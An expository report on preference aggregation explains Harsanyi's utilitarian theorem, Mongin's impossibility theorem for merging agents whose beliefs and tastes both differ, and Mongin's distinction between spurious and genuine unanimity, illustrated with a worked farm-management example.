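# Merging agents who hold different beliefs: Mongin's impossibility theorem and spurious unanimity

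## Merging two agents who share the same beliefs

Preference aggregation is the study of how to combine several agents' preferences into one set. In the smallest case, two agents with different goals consider building a single agent to act for both, and must decide what it should want and believe. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1950s, usually with a government as the joint agent, but the same mathematics covers other cases. In *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, Hänni (2023) lists a family deciding for its members, a person deciding for their future selves and an AI agent acting for a group of humans, but warns that it is not always obvious how, or whether, the theorem applies. In this report, "the parties" are the agents who merge, and "the merged agent" is the agent they build.

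The standard way to merge agents who differ only in what they want is to have the merged agent maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi showed that the merged agent must do this if it chooses coherently and respects what the parties agree on. He assumed that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the result fails when they don't.

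### States, acts and expected utility

Suppose two siblings, Ann and Bob, inherit a farm and want one manager to run it for both. The manager must choose a crop before anyone knows whether the summer will be dry or wet. A *state* is a way the world may be, here a dry summer or a wet one. An *outcome* is what results, such as a good harvest. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state. Planting wheat is an act that gives a good harvest in a dry summer and a failed harvest in a wet one, and planting barley gives a middling harvest either way.

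Ann cares only about the harvest. Her *utility* assigns a number to each outcome: 1 for a good harvest, 0.6 for a middling one and 0 for a failed one. Her *subjective probability* is her degree of belief in each state, and she puts a dry summer at 0.7. The *subjective expected utility* of an act is the average of her utilities across the states, weighted by her own probabilities:

wheat: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

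barley: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.6

So Ann prefers wheat. If she had given a dry summer a probability of 0.5, wheat would have had an expected utility of 0.5, and she would have preferred barley even with the same desires.

The number 0.6 represents Ann's preferences over gambles, not a quantity of pleasure. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* how to build a utility scale from such preferences. A top outcome is assigned 1 and a bottom outcome 0. The utility of an outcome between them is the chance of the top outcome, with the bottom one otherwise, that the agent finds exactly as good as that outcome. Ann's middling harvest gets 0.6 because she is indifferent between having it for sure and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a good harvest and failure otherwise. Different endpoints would give different numbers for the same preferences,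 related to the old ones as Fahrenheit is to Celsius.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic account of where Ann's probabilities come from in 1954. He started with only an agent's ranking of acts and laid down seven axioms for it. As Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, an agent who satisfies the axioms ranks acts as if by expected utility, with exactly one probability distribution over the states and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and its unit. Roughly, if Ann would rather win a prize if the summer is dry than win the same prize if it is wet, she thinks a dry summer more probable, even if she has no numbers in mind.

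### The Pareto principle

The manager is usually expected, at a minimum, to follow the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Under this principle, when the siblings all share a preference, the merged agent should share it too. Economists use weaker and stronger versions of the principle.

*Pareto indifference* requires that if every party is indifferent between two acts, the merged agent is too. *Weak Pareto* requires that if every party strictly prefers one act to another, the merged agent does too. *Strong Pareto* includes Pareto indifference and also requires the merged agent to strictly prefer an act whenever at least one party strictly prefers it and no party prefers the alternative. The conditions differ in whether they let the merged agent ignore a party. A manager who copied Ann's preferences would satisfy Pareto indifference and weak Pareto, because Ann shares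 any preference or indifference the siblings agree on. The same manager would violate strong Pareto whenever Ann was indifferent and Bob was not.

All of these conditions can apply *ex ante*, when the parties compare acts before the uncertainty about the state is resolved, or *ex post*, when they compare outcomes after it is resolved. Harsanyi used the ex ante form, and most of the controversy in this subject comes from that choice.

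### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose Bob cares only about the marsh birds on the farm, with utility 1 if they thrive, 0.5 if a few remain and 0 if there are none. Planting wheat leaves no birds if the summer is dry. If the summer is wet, the wheat field floods, the crop fails and the birds thrive. Planting barley leaves a few birds either way. Both siblings accept the weather service's forecast of a 0.7 chance of a dry summer.

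Harsanyi's theorem covers this case. Suppose that the parties and the merged agent all maximise expected utility, that they all face the same known probabilities, and that Pareto indifference holds. Then the merged agent's utility W is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, up to a constant:

W = a × (Ann's utility) + b × (Bob's utility) + c

Nothing in the premises mentions adding anything up, so it is worth seeing where the sum comes from. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk have an elementary argument, which carries over to the farm as follows. Consider two gambles on a fair coin. In the *matched* gamble, heads brings a good harvest and thriving birds, and tails brings a failed harvest and no birds. In the *split* gamble, heads brings a good harvest and no birds, and tails brings a failed harvest and thriving birds. Ann has an even chance of a good harvest in both gambles and does not care about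 anything else, so she is indifferent. So is Bob, who has an even chance of thriving birds in both. By Pareto indifference the manager must be indifferent as well, which means that

W(good, thriving) + W(failed, none) = W(good, none) + W(failed, thriving).

If W(failed, none) is set to zero, the value of pleasing both siblings is the value of pleasing Ann alone, a, plus the value of pleasing Bob alone, b. The siblings' scales determine the values of in-between outcomes. When the birds are held at none, Bob has no stake. Ann is indifferent between a middling harvest and a 0.6 chance of a good one, so the manager is too, and W(middling, none) = 0.6a. Likewise, W(failed, few) = 0.5b. Comparing another pair of coin gambles then gives W(middling, few) = 0.6a + 0.5b, which is the weighted sum.

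The example is easy because the siblings' interests do not overlap. Hänni proves the general case with geometry. Each utility function is written as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. Suppose the merged agent's list is not a weighted sum of the parties' lists plus a constant. Then it has a nonzero component, w, at right angles to every party's list and to the constant list. Now take the lottery that gives every outcome the same probability, and shift the probabilities slightly in the direction of w. They still add up to one, because the entries of w sum to zero. No party's expected utility changes, but the merged agent's rises by the size of the shift times the squared length of w. The merged agent therefore has a strict preference where every party is indifferent, which violates Pareto indifference. Several proofs of this kind exist, partly because Harsanyi's own contained a mistake,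 according to Peitler and Schlag (2024) in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*.

The manager can now choose a crop. At the shared probability of 0.7 the siblings disagree, and the answer depends on the weights:

| Expected utility of | Wheat | Barley |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bob | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Manager with weights 3/4 (Ann) and 1/4 (Bob) | 0.600 | 0.575 |
| Manager with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.55 |

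If the weights add up to one, the manager switches from barley to wheat when Ann's passes two thirds.

The theorem still holds approximately if the merged agent only nearly satisfies the Pareto principle. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2025) lets the agent depart from the parties' unanimous ranking, provided that following the ranking would never lower the agent's own utility by more than some small amount ε. The agent's utility function then lies within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the parties' utility functions.

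A more basic complaint is that the premises are stronger than they look. The 2022 essay *Harsanyi's trick* traces the additive form to the combination of two steps that seem harmless separately: the overall value of a gamble depends only on how good it is for each individual, and everyone involved, including the merged agent, values gambles by their expectation. In the coin gambles, suppose the manager thinks it bad for one sibling to get everything while the other gets nothing. The manager would then prefer the matched gamble, which never ends that way, to the split gamble, which always does. Pareto indifference forbids this preference because neither sibling shares it. Some philosophers respond by keeping the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain and dropping it for uncertain prospects.

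This is a strong point about justice, but it seems weaker when two agents are designing a joint agent for their own use. They choose before the coin lands, and if either of them minds unequal results, that concern already belongs in that agent's own utility function. They seem to have no reason to give the joint agent a preference that neither of them has.

### What the theorem leaves open

Pareto indifference alone does not determine the sign of the weights. A manager who maximised *minus* the sum of the siblings' utilities would be indifferent whenever both of them were, but would otherwise work against them. According to Nascimento, if the merged agent must find one act at least as good as another whenever every party does, no weight need be negative, and under strong Pareto all the weights can be positive.

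The weights may also not be unique. If Ann and Bob had identical utilities, any division of the weight between them would produce the same manager. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin 2008) gives the condition for unique weights, which is that for each party there must be some pair of lotteries between which only that party has a preference.

Choosing the size of the weights is harder, because their effect depends on the scale of the utilities. If we double all of Ann's utilities and halve her weight, the manager behaves exactly as before. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the scales are fixed. One proposal is to scale each party's utility from 0 at the worst alternative to 1 at the best, and then add the utilities. Peitler and Schlag derive two rules of this sort from axioms. One rule uses the worst and best of the alternatives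 currently available, while the other uses the worst and best of all those that could arise in the setting.

The choice of scale can change the decision. Suppose the siblings could conceivably sell the farm to a developer one day, though neither crop makes a sale more likely. Ann thinks a sale is no worse than a failed harvest, so her scale stays the same. Bob dreads a sale so much that if it scores 0 on his scale, an unsold farm scores 0.75 with no birds, 0.875 with a few birds and 1 with thriving birds. With equal weights, wheat now scores 0.7625 and barley 0.7375, so the manager plants wheat, whereas the scale based on the menu led to barley. Bob has lost influence over the crop because he has a strong opinion about something else. Harsanyi's premises do not determine which scale is right, so the parties have to settle that themselves, by bargaining or by some standard of fairness.

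Harsanyi also took his result as support for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from preferences over gambles reflect attitudes to risk and need not measure welfare. Mongin and Pivato think the objection leaves Harsanyi's reading possible but unproven. Parties who only want a joint agent don't have to settle this dispute, because they need a manager who makes acceptable choices, not a measure of anyone's welfare.

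### The premise of shared probabilities

All of the farm calculations used the same probability of a dry summer. Harsanyi's framework also assumes shared probabilities, because it uses the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which agents choose among lotteries with given probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that this presupposes that all the parties face the same lotteries, so they can differ in tastes but not in beliefs. They consider this a serious restriction because, they observe, everyone wants peace and prosperity, and much political disagreement is over how to achieve them.

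Economists speak of *risk* when the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and of *uncertainty* when they are not, as in a bet on a horse race. Planting a crop is more like betting on a horse race. If Bob distrusts the weather service and gives a dry summer a probability of 0.4, then wheat is a different lottery for him than for Ann, and the theorem has no single object for them both to rank. In Savage's framework, they rank acts instead. An act assigns outcomes to states and includes no probabilities, so Ann and Bob can both rank wheat against barley whatever each of them believes about the weather.

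Harsanyi's result survives the move to Savage's framework as long as the beliefs coincide. Let p be the shared probability of a dry summer, let A and B be Ann's and Bob's utilities, and take the weighted sum of the siblings' expected utilities for some act:

a × (p × A(dry) + (1 − p) × A(wet)) + b × (p × B(dry) + (1 − p) × B(wet))

Because p is the same in both brackets, it factors out:

p × (a × A(dry) + b × B(dry)) + (1 − p) × (a × A(wet) + b × B(wet))

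This is the expected utility of a single agent who believes p and whose utility is the weighted sum. Mongin and Pivato note that similar algebra would apply if the siblings wanted the same things and differed only in their beliefs. The common utility would factor out, and the merged agent would hold a weighted average of their probabilities, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool.

We can merge agents who differ only in their tastes or only in their beliefs, but Ann and Bob now differ in both. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, ask whether Harsanyi's theorem has any counterpart in Savage's framework, where probabilities are purely subjective. The natural candidate is a manager who uses a weighted sum of the siblings' utilities and a probability of 0.55 for a dry summer, halfway between Ann's 0.7 and Bob's 0.4. Would that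 manager still prefer whatever Ann and Bob both prefer?

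## Mongin's theorem: why the merger fails when beliefs differ

The answer is no, and the choice of crop already shows it. With Ann's probability of a dry summer at 0.7 and Bob's at 0.4, both siblings prefer wheat. Ann expects a dry summer and a good harvest. Bob expects a wet summer, in which the field floods and the birds thrive. The manager who splits the difference between their beliefs prefers barley:

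| Expected utility of | Wheat | Barley |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (dry summer: 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bob (dry summer: 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Manager (dry summer: 0.55, equal weights) | 0.50 | 0.55 |

This violates weak Pareto. Changing the weights would not help, because at a probability of 0.55 barley beats wheat by 0.05 whatever weights the manager uses. Changing the probability would not help a manager with equal weights either, because wheat pleases exactly one sibling in each kind of summer and so scores 0.5 in both, while barley scores 0.55 in both.

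The decision theorist Howard Raiffa published the classic example of this kind in 1968. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, reworks it with two people who both prefer an option y to an option x, one by an expected utility of 5.0 to 4.4 and the other by 6.9 to 4.1. When their utilities are averaged, x has the higher utility in both possible states, 6 to 5 in one and 6 to 4 in the other. An agent with those utilities would choose x whatever it believed, so the reversal can't be due to how the example averages the beliefs.

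Ann and Bob both want wheat planted, but for opposite reasons, so it is debatable whether the manager should plant it just because they agree. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement has no normative force. His theorem covers the case where the manager has to respect it anyway.

A manager can get the crop right by changing the weights and the probability together. With Ann's probability of 0.7 for a dry summer and three quarters of the weight on Ann, the manager plants wheat, as in the earlier calculation. But this manager violates Pareto indifference in another choice. Suppose two plans bring the same harvest and differ only in what happens to the birds. Under the first, the birds thrive if the summer is wet and disappear if it is dry. Under the second, they thrive with a known chance of 0.6, whatever the weather, and otherwise disappear.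 Bob gives a wet summer a probability of 0.6, so he is indifferent between the plans. Ann doesn't care about birds, so she is indifferent too. The manager gives a wet summer a probability of only 0.3, so the manager strictly prefers the second plan.

Weak Pareto fails after a small change to the example. If we lower the known chance in the second plan to 0.55 and add a very slightly better harvest to the first, both siblings now strictly prefer the first plan, but the manager still prefers the second.

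A manager who cares about the birds can avoid this mistake only by using Bob's probabilities. By the same reasoning, a manager who cares about the harvest must use Ann's. No manager with a single set of probabilities can do both, so one of the siblings must get no weight.

### What Mongin proved

Mongin proved the general result in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) for agents who satisfy Savage's axioms. These axioms require infinitely many states, because the agent must be able to divide events ever more finely. In 1998 he restated the result in a simpler framework from Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, which allows as few as two states and lets an act assign a lottery with known chances to a state. For example, planting a risky seed might lead to an even chance of a good or a failed harvest if the summer is dry.

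Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the motivating example of an insurer who wants to market a new policy and consults a panel of experts. The insurer doesn't know how to elicit their probabilities and can only ask them to rank the possible policies. It seems natural to require that the insurer's own ranking respect any preference all the experts share. It also seems natural to require that it be as coherent as theirs, meaning that it ranks policies by their expected utility for some probabilities and some utilities.

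Mongin calls a party a *probability dictator* if the merged agent has exactly that party's probabilities, and a *utility dictator* if the merged agent has that party's utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. An *overall dictator* is both. These terms describe only a match between the merged agent and a party, and don't imply that the party took control. There are also inverse dictators, whose utilities the merged agent reverses.

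The theorem assumes that the parties differ enough in both their utilities and their probabilities. Their utilities are *affinely independent* if we can't write any one of them as a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, even with negative weights. Mongin shows that this holds exactly when, for each party, there is a pair of lotteries between which it has a preference and all the others are indifferent. This is the condition that makes Harsanyi's weights unique. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, calls it "Preference Diversity" and states it with pairs of outcomes. The parties' probabilities are *linearly independent* if we can't write any one of them as a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many states as parties, so three siblings who disagree only about the chance of a dry summer can't have linearly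 independent probabilities, because there are only two states, dry and not dry.

The 1998 results are as follows:

| What is independent | Under Pareto indifference | Under weak Pareto | Under strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probabilities | A utility dictator or an inverse one | A utility dictator | A contradiction, unless all parties have the same tastes or exactly opposite ones |
| The utilities | A probability dictator | A probability dictator | A contradiction, unless all parties have the same probabilities |
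| Both | An overall dictator or an inverse one | An overall dictator | A contradiction |

With two parties, the probabilities are independent if they differ at all, and the utilities are independent if the parties' tastes are neither the same nor exact opposites. When both conditions hold, a merged agent can satisfy weak Pareto only if it copies one party completely, and it can't satisfy strong Pareto.

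The 1995 theorem has the same pattern. According to the abstract of the working paper (Mongin 1993), *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* first showed that the merged agent's utilities and probabilities must each be weighted combinations of the parties' own. Mongin called these constraints "overdetermined", and they imply dictatorship once the parties differ enough. He also assumed some minimum agreement among the parties for every condition except Pareto indifference. Without any agreement, weak Pareto might never apply, because it requires everyone to have the same strict preference.

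The 1998 version doesn't have to assume this agreement, because it follows from the difference in tastes that the theorem requires. If each party has a pair of lotteries where it strictly prefers one and everyone else is indifferent, we can mix all the preferred lotteries in equal proportions and do the same with the less preferred ones. Every party then strictly prefers the first mixture to the second.

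Agents with different beliefs can merge in some cases, though people sometimes summarize the theorem as saying they cannot. A manager who copies Ann in everything satisfies Pareto indifference and weak Pareto, though not strong Pareto. If the siblings wanted the same things, the manager could average their probabilities and satisfy even strong Pareto. The merger fails when the siblings differ in both beliefs and tastes and the manager must give some weight to each of them.

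### The proof for two parties

Let p1 and u1 be the first party's probabilities and utilities, p2 and u2 the second party's, and p0 and u0 the merged agent's. Let V1(f) be the first party's expected utility from an act f, calculated with p1 and u1, with V2 and V0 defined in the same way.

The first step is Harsanyi's theorem, with acts in place of lotteries. Acts can contain lotteries, so we can mix two acts by tossing a coin between them, and every agent values the mixture at the average of the two. The geometric proof of Harsanyi's theorem needs nothing more than this. Pareto indifference therefore implies that there are weights a1 and a2 and a constant b such that, for every act f,

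V0(f) = a1 × V1(f) + a2 × V2(f) + b

The weighted sum is a good way to rank acts, but it doesn't by itself complete the merger. V1 and V2 use different probabilities, and the merged agent must produce the same ranking with a single set of probabilities and a single utility function.

To see whether it can, pick any outcome x0 and set everyone's utility for it to zero, which only moves the zero points of the scales. The act that brings x0 in every state is then worth zero to everyone, so b is zero. Next take an act that brings some outcome x in one state s, and x0 in every other state. All but one of the terms in each expected utility vanish, which leaves

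p0(s) × u0(x) = a1 × p1(s) × u1(x) + a2 × p2(s) × u2(x)

This must hold for every state s and every outcome x. Each side of the equation forms a table with a row for each state and a column for each outcome. In the left-hand table, every row is a multiple of the same list of utilities, so the table is called *rank one*. For any two rows and any two columns of such a table, the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry equals the top-right entry times the bottom-left one.

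If we multiply out the right side for states s and t and outcomes x and y, most of the terms cancel, and the difference between the two products is

a1 × a2 × [p1(s)p2(t) − p1(t)p2(s)] × [u1(x)u2(y) − u1(y)u2(x)]

The two sides of the equation can match only if this expression is zero for every choice of states and outcomes. The first bracket is always zero only if p1 is a multiple of p2, and since probabilities add up to one, that makes them identical. The second is always zero only if u1 is a multiple of u2, which means the parties' tastes are the same or exactly opposite. If neither condition holds, both brackets are nonzero for some states and outcomes. Then a1 × a2 must be zero, so at least one party has no weight.

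They can't both have zero weight, because the merged agent would then be indifferent between all acts, and the theorem assumes that it has some preferences. Suppose the first party keeps its weight. The equation becomes

p0(s) × u0(x) = a1 × p1(s) × u1(x)

Adding this up over all the states gives u0 = a1 × u1, because each set of probabilities sums to one, so p0 = p1. The merged agent has the first party's probabilities and, if a1 is positive, its tastes. If a1 is negative, the first party is an inverse dictator. Weak Pareto excludes that case, because there are acts that both parties prefer and an inverted agent would reject. Strong Pareto fails in either case, because it requires both weights to be positive and we have just shown that one of them is zero.

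A numerical case makes the failure easier to see. Suppose Ann gives a dry summer 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2. The zero outcome is a failed harvest with no birds, and each sibling gives 1 to getting what they care about. With a weight of 1 each, the right side of the equation is:

| | Good harvest, no birds | Failed harvest, thriving birds |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wet | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The product of the top-left and bottom-right entries is 0.64, and the product of the other two is 0.04. Changing the weights would multiply each column by a constant, which would multiply both products by the same number, so the products could become equal only if one weight were zero. If these entries belonged to a single agent, the first column would imply that the agent thinks a dry summer is four times as likely as a wet one, and the second column would imply the reverse.

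### More than two parties

For larger groups, Mongin adds the basic equation up over the states, which shows that u0 is the weighted sum of the parties' utilities. He then substitutes this back into the equation. With the terms collected, the result is that for every state s and outcome x,

a1 × [p0(s) − p1(s)] × u1(x) + a2 × [p0(s) − p2(s)] × u2(x) + … = 0

with one term for each party. If the utilities are independent, no such sum can be zero unless every coefficient is zero. So each party either has no weight or has exactly the merged agent's probabilities. This is the argument about the birds again, in algebraic form.

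The word "dictator" is a little misleading here. Suppose four out of ten parties hold the same beliefs. A merged agent with those beliefs can weigh all four against each other, as Harsanyi's theorem describes. The other six get no weight, even though some of them may want almost the same things as the four.

If the probabilities are independent instead, a similar substitution shows that every party with nonzero weight must have either the merged agent's tastes or their exact opposite. The merged agent can then average the beliefs of parties who want the same thing, but it can't also serve a party who wants something else.

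The proof does not depend on how much the agents disagree, so it would still hold if Ann gave a dry summer a probability of 0.70 and Bob gave it 0.69. Nakamura finds the same sensitivity to small disagreements among agents whose beliefs are too indefinite to be described by a single probability distribution. The merged agent has to ignore at least one of them unless there is a distribution that they all consider most plausible.

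It does affect how badly an averaging manager goes wrong, though. Give the siblings equal weights. For each state and outcome, the average of their probability-weighted utilities is

½ × (p1u1 + p2u2) = [½ × (p1 + p2)] × [½ × (u1 + u2)] + ¼ × (p1 − p2) × (u1 − u2)

The first term on the right is the expected utility of the manager who averages both beliefs and tastes. The second term, which that manager leaves out, is the difference in beliefs multiplied by the difference in tastes. For wheat, the second term is 0.15, the gap between the siblings' average expected utility of 0.65 and the manager's 0.50. For barley it is zero, because barley has the same result in either kind of summer.

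When the siblings nearly agree in beliefs or in tastes, the missing term is small, and the manager will override them only on choices where both are nearly indifferent. So two parties whose beliefs differ by one percentage point can't have an exact merger, but this may matter little to them.

### Groups that escape the theorem

The missing term also suggests how to find a group for which averaging works exactly. Ann and Bob are a difficult pair because their beliefs and tastes are correlated. The sibling who expects a dry summer also gains from it if they plant wheat. Suppose two cousins, Carol and Dan, also have a claim on the farm. Carol has Ann's beliefs and cares about the birds, and Dan has Bob's beliefs and cares about the harvest.

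| | Probability of a dry summer | Cares about | Wheat | Barley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.7 | Harvest | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bob | 0.4 | Birds | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Carol | 0.7 | Birds | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Dan | 0.4 | Harvest | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average of the four | | | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Manager | 0.55 | Both equally | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The manager's figures now match the average of the four exactly. They do so for every act, not only for these two, because the sum factors:

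¼ × (p1u1 + p1u2 + p2u1 + p2u2) = [½ × (p1 + p2)] × [½ × (u1 + u2)]

So a manager who averages both beliefs and tastes ranks acts by a sum of the four parties' expected utilities with positive weights, which is enough for strong Pareto. The manager still plants barley, but this no longer overrides a unanimous preference, since the cousins prefer barley. More generally, the merger works if beliefs and tastes are uncorrelated across the group after accounting for the weights.

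Mongin's 1995 paper includes an example of a non-trivial merger among parties who fail the independence conditions. He later credited a 1988 dissertation by J. Goodman with an earlier analysis of groups larger than two.

These groups are rare because even a tiny private interest can spoil them. Suppose Dan also cares a little about an old barn that matters to nobody else. If Dan has any weight, the manager must judge the barn's prospects by his probability of 0.4, and so must use 0.4 for everything. But Ann and Dan both care about the harvest, and their beliefs about it average to 0.4 only if Ann has no weight. Carol loses her weight in the same way, because she and Bob both care about the birds. If the manager ignores Dan instead, Ann is the only one left who cares about the harvest, and the manager must also ignore either her or Bob.

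Real people and organisations usually have some concern that nobody else in the group shares exactly, so their utilities are usually independent when the outcomes are described in enough detail. But affine independence requires at least one more outcome than there are parties, so a million voters facing five possible outcomes can't satisfy it. Linear independence of their probabilities would require at least a million states. For such a group, the theorem doesn't settle whether a merger exists, and the answer depends on the group's particular combination of beliefs and tastes.

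Two parties have no such room. Apart from shared beliefs and shared tastes, their only escape is to have exactly opposite tastes, and it is a strange one. Suppose Ann and Bob agreed about nothing, so that Bob's utility was always minus Ann's, while their probabilities of a dry summer stayed at 0.7 and 0.4. Give Ann a weight of 3 and Bob a weight of 1. The sum factors into Ann's utilities and a probability of

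(3 × 0.7 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.85

Both weights are positive, so this manager satisfies strong Pareto. Yet it wants everything that Ann wants and nothing that Bob wants. It is also more confident of a dry summer than either of them, because Bob's doubts pushed its belief further from his. A manager can therefore satisfy the Pareto principle without being a fair compromise.

### Earlier impossibility results

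The four relatives' manager averaged their beliefs, averaged their utilities and combined the two. The same method failed for Ann and Bob alone. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) asked whether any method of this general kind works for every group. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option if all its members would prefer another. They proved that the only way to form the group's beliefs under these conditions is to copy one member's.

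Mongin's theorem shows that dropping the separation between beliefs and values, for instance by letting the manager give more credence to Ann's forecast because she cares about the harvest, does not avoid the problem. Mongin assumes no general rule for merging agents. He takes one group with fixed beliefs and tastes and asks whether any suitable merged agent exists for it, however its probabilities were chosen. A rule for every group must also handle the groups that are hard to merge. Because Mongin considers only one group, he needs the independence conditions to ensure that it is one of these.

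The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish had already proved the result for two parties, in a framework like that of Anscombe and Aumann. Mongin credits their 1989 article, *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*, with this version. He extended the result to any number of parties and to Savage's axioms, and worked out what each version of the Pareto principle implies.

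All of these proofs assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, the table doesn't have to factor, and the weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities can serve as the merged agent's ranking. Mongin considers this too easy a solution, because the merged agent no longer has definite probabilities. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), by the same three researchers, examines two parties whose utilities may vary with the state but can still be identified, and finds that a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions.

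In his 1998 article, Mongin tried to find a way out along these lines, but he came to think that a more basic requirement had to be dropped. Either the merged agent stops maximising expected utility, or it stops respecting some of the preferences that all the parties share. He had a "highly qualified" preference for the second option.

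## Spurious and genuine unanimity

If a merged agent may ignore some preferences that all the parties share, it needs a way to tell which ones. In a paper he wrote in 1997 and published almost two decades later, Mongin suggested looking at why the parties agree. Unanimity is *genuine* when the parties share a preference for the same reasons, and *spurious* when their reasons conflict.

For agents who maximise expected utility, the reasons are the probabilities they give to states and the utilities they give to outcomes. Ann and Bob differ in both, so their agreement on wheat is spurious. If both had expected a dry summer and cared about the harvest, their agreement would have been genuine.

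Mongin's own example is a proposed bridge over the river between a poor country with traditional crafts, farming and customs and a neighbour that grew rich quickly at the expense of its traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for the bridge once the people of the poor country agree to it. One group there expects an influx of foreign goods, people and techniques to replace a way of life it considers backward. The rest think their country is too small to interest foreign businessmen, so they expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing the way of life they love. Everyone wants the bridge, but the second group would oppose it if they accepted the first group's forecast. Mongin holds that the organisation should not base its case for the bridge on this agreement.

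Mongin assumes that all the parties in the example have thought carefully and can defend their preferences, so the problem doesn't depend on anyone being irrational. He finds fault with how the reasons are spread across the group.

### The argument from reasons

Mongin's argument has three premises about the merged agent, which he calls the social observer:

1. If the merged agent ranks one option above another, it should have reasons for doing so.
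2. The parties' preferences between the options are not, in themselves, such a reason.
3. The merged agent may draw its reasons only from the parties' preferences and from the parties' own reasons for them.

The second premise prevents the merged agent from appealing to the bare fact that everyone prefers the bridge, and the third leaves it with only the parties' reasons. When these conflict, it would need a further principle to choose between them, which the third premise does not allow. Neither the shared preference nor its opposite therefore binds the agent, and Mongin says that its deliberation then has no determinate outcome. So the argument removes one reason for Ann and Bob's manager to plant wheat, but it does not show that the manager should plant barley.

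To defend the second premise, Mongin separates the Pareto principle from three ideas that he thinks people confuse with it. The first is democracy. Voters may unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them like least, for strategic reasons, and a democrat will respect the result even though they do not all prefer that candidate. The second is taste. Preferring reading to gymnastics does not give a person a claim on public money for libraries, and Mongin sees no reason why this should change when everyone has the same taste. The third is welfare. A smoker may prefer to go on smoking although stopping would be better for him. The principle of choosing whatever is better for everyone deserves to be taken seriously, but it concerns what is good for people, which may differ from what they prefer.

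This defence fits a government better than it fits a farm manager. Ann and Bob own the farm, so what they want done with it matters. Mongin could answer that this is the democratic idea again, which he does not reject.

A harder problem is that the manager already counts preferences without asking for reasons. Utilities only represent preferences, and Harsanyi's weighted sum takes Bob's liking for birds as given. If his preference for wheat needs a reason before it counts, why doesn't his preference for birds? Within expected utility theory, the answer is that we don't look for reasons beyond probabilities and utilities. But Mongin does not think this is always where we should stop, as his later argument about choices without uncertainty shows.

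### The duel

Gilboa and colleagues give a starker example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, which one will win and the other will not survive. Either of them can still back out. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing. A man who thinks he will win with probability q has an expected utility from fighting of

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−5) = 6q − 5

This is positive if q is greater than 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If each man is 90 per cent sure he will win, each expects 0.4 from the duel and prefers it to staying at home.

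The two men's chances of winning must add up to 100 per cent, but the chances they give themselves add up to 180. If they agreed on the chances, their expected utilities would add up to −4, so they could not both expect to gain. A merged agent that gave the men equal weight would also value the duel at −4, because their utilities add up to 1 − 5 whoever wins. It would therefore reject the duel whatever it believed, including if it averaged their beliefs and gave each man an even chance. A merged agent would favour the duel only if its beliefs and utilities were close to those of one of the men. If it adopted the first man's beliefs, it would have to give his utilities more than eleven times the weight of the other's.

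Most people will agree that this unanimity does not justify the duel, but the example is persuasive partly because somebody dies and at least one of the men is wildly overconfident. They can't both have better than an even chance. The choice of crop is a better test of whether conflicting reasons undermine unanimity, because neither crop is a disaster and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 for a dry summer could both be reasonable. So the case against following the siblings' agreement is less obvious.

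### How to construct such cases

Mongin gives a general recipe. Take an event E that the first party thinks more likely than not and the second party thinks less likely than not. Then take two outcomes, c and d, such that the first party prefers c and the second prefers d. Let act f bring c if E happens and d if it doesn't, and let act g do the reverse. For a party that gives E the probability p, the expected utility of f exceeds that of g by

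(2p − 1) × (utility of c − utility of d)

Both factors are positive for the first party and negative for the second, so their product is positive for each. Both parties therefore prefer f, although they disagree about which outcome is better and about which outcome f is more likely to bring.

The recipe needs an event to which one party gives a probability above one half and the other a probability below it. If the parties can divide states finely enough, as Savage's axioms require, any difference in their probabilities is enough to construct such an event. Suppose that Ann gives a dry summer a probability of 0.70 and Bob gives it 0.69. Add a spinner that both believe has a 0.72 chance of stopping on red, whatever the weather. Let E be the event that the summer is dry and the spinner stops on red. Ann gives E a probability of 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.504, and Bob gives it 0.69 × 0.72 = 0.4968, so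 their probabilities for E are on opposite sides of one half.

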